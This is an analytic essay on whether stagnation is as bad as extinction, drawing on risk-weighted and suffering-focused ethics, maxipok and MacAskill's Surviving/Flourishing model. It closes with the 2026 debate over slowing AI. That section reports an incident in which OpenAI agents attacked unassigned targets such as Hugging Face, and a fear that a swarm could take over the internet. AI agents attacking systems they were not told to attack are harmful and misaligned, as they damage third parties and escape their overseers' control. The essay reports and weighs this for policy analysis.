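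How much more it has to matter before a future becomes worse than nothing depends on how common misery is. Let N be the number of life-years in a future, m the share of them that are miserable, and w the weight of a miserable year relative to a good one. The value of the future is

N × [(1 − m) − wm]

and this is negative when w is greater than (1 − m)/m. If 1% of years are miserable, the future is worse than nothing when a miserable year counts more than 99 times as much as a good one. If 0.1% are miserable, the limit is 999.

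For someone who cares only about the total amount of suffering, the share of life-years that are miserable hardly matters. Suppose that a plateau has 10¹⁸ life-years, of which 1% are miserable, and a mature civilisation has 10³⁴, of which 0.1% are. The mature civilisation has a rate of misery ten times lower but contains 10¹⁵ times as many miserable life-years. On this view, never developing the technology that makes such a civilisation possible would be no loss.

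Some evidence also supports pessimism about the rate. Average human wellbeing has risen greatly over the past few centuries, but farms have kept more and more animals in worsening conditions. Mogensen cites a figure of nearly nine billion chickens raised for meat in the United States in 2007. Many people think such lives are not worth living, though some agricultural economists disagree. A mature civilisation might treat digital minds the same way, and could copy them far more easily than farms breed chickens. On the other hand, a civilisation that plateaued would have no new means of preventing disease or the suffering of wild animals.

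Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) tried to weigh such considerations together in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They asked, for example, what follows if we add up the welfare of all sentient beings now on Earth and extrapolate it into the future. Overall, they concluded that efforts to prevent extinction do more good than harm in expectation.

In a reply written for an exercise, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who had agreed beforehand to argue against this conclusion, object that much depends on how humanity ends. An engineered disease might leave wild animals suffering as before, while a large enough asteroid might end all suffering on Earth. Survivors could also take wild animals to other planets or build software that suffers, so human survival could be worse than extinction even if nobody intended harm.

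One member of the team nevertheless came to think that survival is good in expectation. They argue that the extremes matter most, because a civilisation that deliberately used advanced AI to create as much value as possible would create far more than one that produced good or bad things by accident, and hardly anyone would want to create as much misery as possible. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes someone will pursue value on that scale. Factory farming shows how much suffering people can cause while pursuing something else, and a civilisation that spread across the galaxy for profit or prestige might do the same.

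The reply also contains a more radical objection. Its author would refuse a week of the worst possible torture whatever happiness came afterwards, and concludes that no amount of happiness can justify some kinds of suffering. But people accept tiny risks of an agonising death for small pleasures, such as a drive to the beach. If no amount of happiness could make up for such agony, it is hard to see how even a one-in-a-billion chance of it could be worth taking. Perhaps people are irrational to take these risks, or perhaps imagining the torture vividly makes them overestimate how much happiness would outweigh it. The objection gives some reason to doubt that happiness and suffering can be added up on one scale, but it doesn't show that every large civilisation would be worse than nothing.

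These points about extinction apply equally to stagnation, because a plateau also forgoes the extremes. Both failures lose the mature future if it would be good on balance and avoid it if it would be bad. The views differ mainly on what to do about particular dangers. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that work against the sources of extinction risk also prevents smaller catastrophes, which humanity would survive but which would probably make its future worse. Even someone who expects the future to be bad may therefore have a reason to prevent pandemics, but they have no similar reason to speed up space settlement.

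### Caution about the future

People can also turn down a good future because it comes with a chance of a terrible one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future also make a long and miserable one slightly more likely, because humanity may survive without being happy. He argues that a risk-averse person may therefore do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it.

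His example of risk aversion is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49, or one with an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first. If she does, she is giving the worse outcome more weight than its probability warrants. Her preference doesn't depend on a ceiling on value, since the hundredth bird pleases her as much as the first.

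Pettigrew represents this with a theory by Lara Buchak. Put the possible outcomes in order from the worst value, u₁, to the best. Let P₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, P₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. The risk-weighted value is

u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r turns chances into weights. If r(x) is x, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(x) is x^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of 0.35, so the risky reserve is worth as much as 35 species for certain.

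A later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), applies this to four futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinary happiness for one person. The last column is derived from his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
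| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By expected value, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth about a billion units. With the weights in the last column, raising that chance by the same amount is better, because the happy future has only about a fifth of the miserable one's weight, despite being a hundred times as likely.

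We can add the plateau to this model by supposing that someone could guarantee the second future. By expected value, the present prospect is worth about 10¹⁴, so guaranteeing the plateau would lose 99.9% as much value as extinction would, as the symmetry claim says. With the risk-averse weights, the present prospect is worth about −10¹², so the guaranteed plateau and extinction would both be improvements, and the plateau would be the better of the two.

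The reversal depends mostly on how unlikely Pettigrew assumes the happy future to be. On his figures, the reversal happens once the exponent in r is above about 1.4. If the happy future had a 1% chance and the miserable one a 0.01% chance, with the same ratio between them, the exponent would have to be above 2. Pettigrew shows that his result survives large changes in the probability of extinction, but it is much less secure if the happy future is more likely than he assumes. He doesn't commit to the conclusion, and says he hopes to make people think harder about risk in moral decisions.

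Pettigrew also suggests that even people who aren't risk-averse should choose as if they were. For example, a climber roped to seven others must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section, and three of them would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who may harm others should give extra weight to the preferences of the more cautious among them. The same reasoning would apply to choices that may harm future generations, which will probably include many cautious people.

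Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this case better. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first measuring the patient's attitude to risk. Future people raise a further difficulty, since what we do now may affect how cautious they are. Imagine that a child born to you now would face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, while a different child born later would be certain of a fairly good life and would grow up to love risk. If you defer to the risk attitude of the child you will actually have, whichever you choose, you should have chosen the other. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, likewise argues that no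 known way of combining individual attitudes to risk gives acceptable results when the choice affects who will exist.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that risk aversion would justify hastening extinction. Someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes a happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war and biological weapons, would also be violent and might leave survivors in a worse world.

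In their most revealing example, two planets each face a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia, and both will have the same outcome. Let utopia be worth 100, dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(x) = x², one planet's gamble is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather end itself. It could do so now, leaving the other planet's gamble in place, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end the danger there too. Waiting is worth −15.5, although it ought to be the better option. The technology would replace some dystopias and some utopias with empty planets, but the lost utopias affect the weighted total more. On this theory, people should refuse a chance to prevent, at no sacrifice, what they regard as an unacceptable gamble, which makes the theory a doubtful guide to whether missing a technology is a loss.

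### The four views compared

As before, the plateau contains 10¹⁸ life-years, 1% of them miserable, and the good mature future contains 10³⁴, 0.1% of them miserable. A miserable year is as bad as 10,000 good years are good on the suffering-focused view, and as bad as one good year is good on the others. For the risk-averse view, r(x) = x², and an attempt to reach maturity has a 90% chance of the good future and a 10% chance of one that is equally large and as bad as the good future is good.

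| View | Extinction | Stagnation | Good mature future | Do the two failures match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 10¹⁸ | 10³⁴ | Yes |
| Procreation asymmetry | −3 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 0 | No, extinction is far worse |
| Suffering-focused | 0 | −10²⁰ | −9 × 10³⁴ | Yes, but neither is a loss |
| Risk-averse | 0 | 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10³³ (for the attempt) | Yes |

The second row uses a narrow version of the asymmetry, leaves out what people now alive might gain from new technology, and sets the value of their living out normal lives at zero. It also assumes that happy new lives offset miserable ones. If they didn't, stagnation would be worth −10¹⁶ and the mature future −10³¹, so extinction would be the best of the three outcomes.

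In the other rows, the mature future is so much larger than the plateau that the two failures almost always lose, or avoid, about the same amount. Whether people should regret the failures varies. Under the suffering-focused view, a weight of 500 instead of 10,000 makes the mature future good and the plateau worse than extinction. Under the risk-averse view, the verdict reverses when the chance of the good future falls below about 71%. The difference between extinction and stagnation is large relative to what they forgo only very close to that point.

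### If nobody knows which view is right

Most people have some sympathy for more than one of these views. One response is to average over them, as in the earlier example of somebody unsure whether value has a ceiling. Someone 90% confident in the total view and 10% confident in the suffering-focused view would then value the mature future at almost zero, because 90% of 10³⁴ and 10% of −9 × 10³⁴ cancel out.

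This calculation assumes that a good year has the same value on both views. We could instead assume that a miserable year is equally bad on both, and that a good year matters 10,000 times less on the suffering-focused view. The mature future would then be worth having unless the person was more than 99.9% confident in the suffering-focused view. Neither view settles which assumption to make. Rozendal treats this as a central difficulty in valuing the long-term future, because the total view and views that give suffering extra weight can both put unlimited value at stake, so neither automatically dominates the other.

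The procreation asymmetry counts for even less in the average, because it puts only 3 × 10¹¹ years at stake in the table, against 10³⁴ on the total view. Someone who gave the total view a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and was otherwise sure of the asymmetry, would still get an average on which stagnation was practically as bad as extinction. Many people will see this as a reason not to average in this way, since the result would depend almost entirely on a view they almost entirely reject.

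A moral parliament like the one Bostrom mentioned would limit the influence of large numbers. If the total view and the asymmetry each held half the seats, every delegate would want to prevent extinction, but only half would care much about avoiding a contented plateau. Delegates for the total view might still win some support for new technology by offering their votes on matters the others cared about more.

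## Where should effort go if the stakes are comparable?

Delegates who agreed that extinction and permanent stagnation would be equally bad would still have to decide how to spend the next million pounds. With equal stakes, the choice depends only on how much the money would lower the probability of each failure, and these reductions may differ enormously. Suppose £500 million a year already goes into preventing one failure and £500 billion into preventing the other, and that doubling either sum would lower the corresponding risk by one percentage point. An extra pound then does about a thousand times as much good when spent on the first. People who compare charitable causes call a problem neglected if it receives few resources, and tractable if a given percentage increase in those resources would achieve a lot.

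### What profit leaves out

A company that invents a better battery or a cancer drug can sell it, so firms already put a lot of money into beneficial technology. But nobody can sell safety from extinction, because people who don't pay for it are just as safe as people who do. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, calls human survival a global public good, which each country has a reason to let others pay for.

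Leigh assumes that the probability of extinction, δ, rises with the world's stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with its defensive capacity, D. Preventive effort, M, can work through either:

dδ/dM = (∂δ/∂A × dA/dM) + (∂δ/∂D × dD/dM)

Both terms are negative because effort can slow the growth of A and speed up the growth of D. Without enough effort, people may become less safe even as their defences improve. If the probability of extinction, δ, is proportional to A/D, and A grows by 10% a year while D grows by 5%, then defences and the probability of extinction both double in about fifteen years.

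Firms profit from adding to A, for example by building more capable AI models, while much of the benefit of adding to D goes to their rivals. Leigh also points out that future people can't vote or buy insurance, and that a politician who prevents a disaster has little to show for it. Past experience is a poor guide. He cites a count of 33 terrorist biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. A government that judged by that record would do almost nothing.

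Bostrom adds that even a world state would capture only the small part of the benefit that goes to people already alive. The quadrillions of people who might live later would pay enormous sums for a little more safety now, if they could.

These arguments about incentives don't establish how large the shortfall is, and some of them also apply to beneficial technology. Inventors rarely earn as much as their work is worth to others, and companies may never develop a drug for people too poor to buy it. But profit still pays for much of the work, and if one firm gives up, a competitor can carry on.

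However, profit is much better at preventing delay than permanent loss. It gives firms a reason to invent things this decade, but nobody profits from making sure that people can still invent things in a thousand years. Preventing permanent stagnation is therefore a public good, like preventing extinction, and most of the benefit again goes to people who can't pay for it. Funding another battery laboratory would probably do little to prevent permanent stagnation. It might be better to store the knowledge that survivors would need after a collapse, or to campaign to make bans on technology expire unless legislators renew them.

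### One rule for both failures

Bostrom's maxipok rule gives equal weight to extinction and permanent stagnation. Under this rule, people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe by definition, so a percentage point of stagnation risk counts as much as a percentage point of extinction risk. A delay in developing a technology matters only if it changes the probability of a catastrophe.

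Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best. He supports it because altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on projects that do much less good than others would. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Extinction could happen whatever we do, so following maximin would mean assuming that it is coming and having a party.

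In the Forethought paper *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy. If it holds, the only way to improve the future much is to make a very good future more likely. Bostrom has similarly written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in value.

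To show what maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Write P₀ and K₀ for these quantities if someone wastes the time or money they control, and P₁ and K₁ if they take the action. With catastrophe at zero, the action improves the future by

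ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok considers only the first.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. The world government's existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. The future is worth 0.95 with the world government and 0.99 without it. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

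The example works only if the danger ends after a century. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in every century and only a world government could stop them, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without one, so the world government would be the better choice for a long future. The 5% loss also has to be permanent. If the government fell after a thousand years and humanity still had a billion years ahead, the loss would be trivial.

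One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually become a nearly ideal one. People who are rich enough, and care at all about doing good, should end up spending almost everything on it, because a second house adds less to its owner's happiness than the first, while a second hospital may save as many lives as the first. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god. Some selfish desires are also impossible to satisfy for everyone who has them, however much wealth there is, as when a billion people each want to be the richest person alive. And a dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could avoid hearing them.

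Another defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups may divide space between them. If those who put resources to the best use control 30% of the stars, the future will have about 30% of the greatest possible value. Star systems may be so easy to defend that the first division lasts indefinitely. They also reject a defence of Dichotomy based on bounded value.

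Although the case against Dichotomy seems strong, a plateau on Earth is still nearly as great a loss as extinction on the additive view, whether or not other futures cluster together. But a civilisation that reaches maturity and then wastes 70% of its resources would lose 70% as much as either, and maxipok gives no reason to prevent that unless the loss is drastic enough to count as a catastrophe.

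Maxipok might still be sensible if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They think some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. The symmetry claim would be weaker if they were wrong. If the effects of laws, dictators and cultural change always fade, then whatever keeps a civilisation on a plateau presumably fades too, and extinction is the only permanent failure left.

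### Surviving and Flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the two kinds of impact with a simpler model. Surviving, S, is the probability that humanity avoids a nearly worthless future this century. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

As an illustration close to his own views, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.08. Perfecting survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting flourishing would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival. In general, the ratio between the two gains is

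S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The first three rows of the table use figures from the *Better Futures* series, and the last row applies the formula to someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks survivors would do well.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
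| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Most of the value that MacAskill thinks humanity will miss has little to do with technology that comes late or never, so his argument is not a case for working on lost benefits instead of extinction. He is mainly worried that people will have great power and use it badly, because they have poor values or institutions. The remedies he suggests include preventing a few people from seizing power, giving AI systems good values, and making better decisions about who owns space and what rights digital minds should have.

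A permanent plateau would usually count as a failure to survive, even if billions of people went on living contentedly. Forethought's *Supplement* to the series treats a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of what we should expect. On the additive view, the plateau's value is far below 0.1%. So the ratio of 36 doesn't support speeding up invention. Work to prevent stagnation instead belongs with work to prevent extinction, but only if something happens before 2100 to make the plateau inevitable. The model assumes that we can't affect the chance of surviving later centuries, so it leaves out stagnation that sets in gradually after 2100.

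Forethought also argues that the simple product overstates the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a world that nearly destroys itself is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if people prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance they live in the badly run world, which has little value to save. Perfecting survival then raises expected value by only 0.0038, and perfecting flourishing raises it by about 185 times as much.

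The correlation could also go the other way. If engineers can get much more out of each computer chip than they now think, AI is probably more dangerous, but a good future could also contain more value. Forethought finds the first argument stronger but admits this is debatable.

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. Most people are much more afraid of dying than of their distant descendants making a subtle moral mistake. The value the US government places on a life implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, but hardly anybody would pay for a better use of distant galaxies. Forethought also guesses, however, that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out.

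If they do cancel out, the difference in scale should decide where effort goes. Forethought puts this difference at about a hundred to one, which would mean moving nearly all effort to flourishing. MacAskill says only that the two are roughly comparable, and regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view. His caution seems right. The estimate of tractability is a guess about a field that hardly exists, and nobody has shown that they can improve the values of people a thousand years from now. Such work may also take years to produce results, and superintelligent systems may already exist by then.

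However, Forethought's writers were once very sceptical that anyone could do useful work on the risk of an AI takeover, but now think they were wrong. They suggest starting with small versions of the problems. For example, rules on asteroid mining might set a precedent for how people later divide up other star systems.

### Changing the order of inventions

Some work reduces both extinction and stagnation, so people don't always have to choose. The most promising example is differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies first. Suppose a tool for designing new pathogens will be ready in ten years, and vaccines that can stop any pathogen in twenty. In between, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses the tool to kill everyone.

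| Policy | Tool arrives | Vaccines arrive | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.6% |
| Delay everything by five years | Year 15 | Year 25 | 9.6% |
| Double the speed of all progress | Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.9% |
| Delay the tool by five years and bring the vaccines forward by five | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0% |

A general slowdown achieves nothing here, because it leaves the gap between the two inventions as long as before. A general speed-up shortens the gap, as in the growth models, but doesn't close it. Changing the order removes the danger and only delays the tool's benefits by five years. A permanent ban on the tool would also remove the danger, but people would never get those benefits. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a five-year delay is negligible but a permanent loss may not be, so anyone who accepts the symmetry claim has a strong reason to prefer changing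 the order to banning the tool.

Leigh makes a similar recommendation without using the term. He thinks the economic problem with AI is the "composition of innovation", not innovation itself. In biology, governments could slow the growth of dangerous capability by screening orders for DNA. Screening might have mattered when researchers spent about six months and $100,000 recreating horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered. Governments could also strengthen defences by monitoring wastewater and funding vaccine methods that work against many diseases.

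The table assumes that people can tell the tool from the vaccine, which is often difficult. Leigh notes that better modelling helps design both vaccines and pathogens, and that faster DNA synthesis helps both doctors and terrorists. AI is even harder to classify, because a more capable system may be both a new danger and the best available defence against other systems. Delaying a technology also requires countries and companies to cooperate, since the tool still arrives in year 10 if one of them keeps developing it.

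Bostrom thinks that order matters for civilisations as well as machines, since a civilisation may be doomed if it acquires certain capabilities before it has enough insight and global coordination. MacAskill and Assadi apply much the same idea to political decisions. They suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, to give people time to think before dividing them in a way that might last for ever. They also want major treaties to lapse unless governments renew them, so that a temporary restriction is less likely to become permanent by accident.

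### How each side prices a slower frontier

A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises MacAskill and Assadi's paper, objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Governments could try to slow AI down, or developers could keep building it and hope to make it safe before somebody less careful builds a dangerous system. In autumn 2026, politicians and AI companies argued publicly about this choice.

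In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees potential losses from both slow and fast AI progress. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he also thinks AI now does so much of the work of building better AI that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that in six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

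Amodei wants developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. Each company would first give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to extend these to authoritarian countries. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right about today's models, a slowdown would meet the condition for option value, which is that people learn something while they wait.

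He doesn't say how many people would die because of a delay, but we can estimate it roughly. If advanced AI would prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a two-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. That threshold is probably too high, because doctors could keep using existing models and slightly better ones during the delay. For someone who counts future generations equally, a tiny reduction would be enough.

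So even people who care only about the living should accept the delay if they believe it would greatly reduce a substantial risk. Andreessen may be right that any deceleration will cause deaths, but Amodei can reply that speed may cause more. They mainly disagree about the size of the danger and about what people would achieve with the extra time.

Other opponents of slowing care more about who gets the technology first. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, delay means losing a lead that may never be regained.

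The formula for existential and trajectory impact can include this cost. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but raise the chance that an authoritarian rival takes the lead from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that the future would be half as good if the rival led. Without the slowdown, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. With it, the future is worth 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. The existential impact of 0.095 and the trajectory impact of −0.09 almost cancel out. Under Maxipok, the slowdown would clearly be the right choice, because halving the value of the future probably isn't drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. If the rival's chance stayed at 10%, the future with the slowdown would be worth 0.855, and the slowdown would be clearly worthwhile.

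Amodei therefore tries to slow AI without giving up the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. But these restrictions make it harder to get China's agreement. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. For Chinese readers who believe this, a slowdown means their country stays behind. Amodei also has commercial interests. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rules that slow everyone down could benefit a company that already leads.

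In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He rejects comparing AI to a roll of the dice because, he argues, the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the risk as a fixed number, including those above. But careful work lowers the risk only if developers know what to do.

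The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that they do. He complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a year or two at those standards would reduce the risk by less than Amodei hopes, while patients would wait just as long for their cures. Someone who gives weight to future generations should then want a longer and stricter slowdown, but someone who counts only people alive today might conclude the opposite, since in Bostrom's timing models very slow safety research is often a reason to launch at once.
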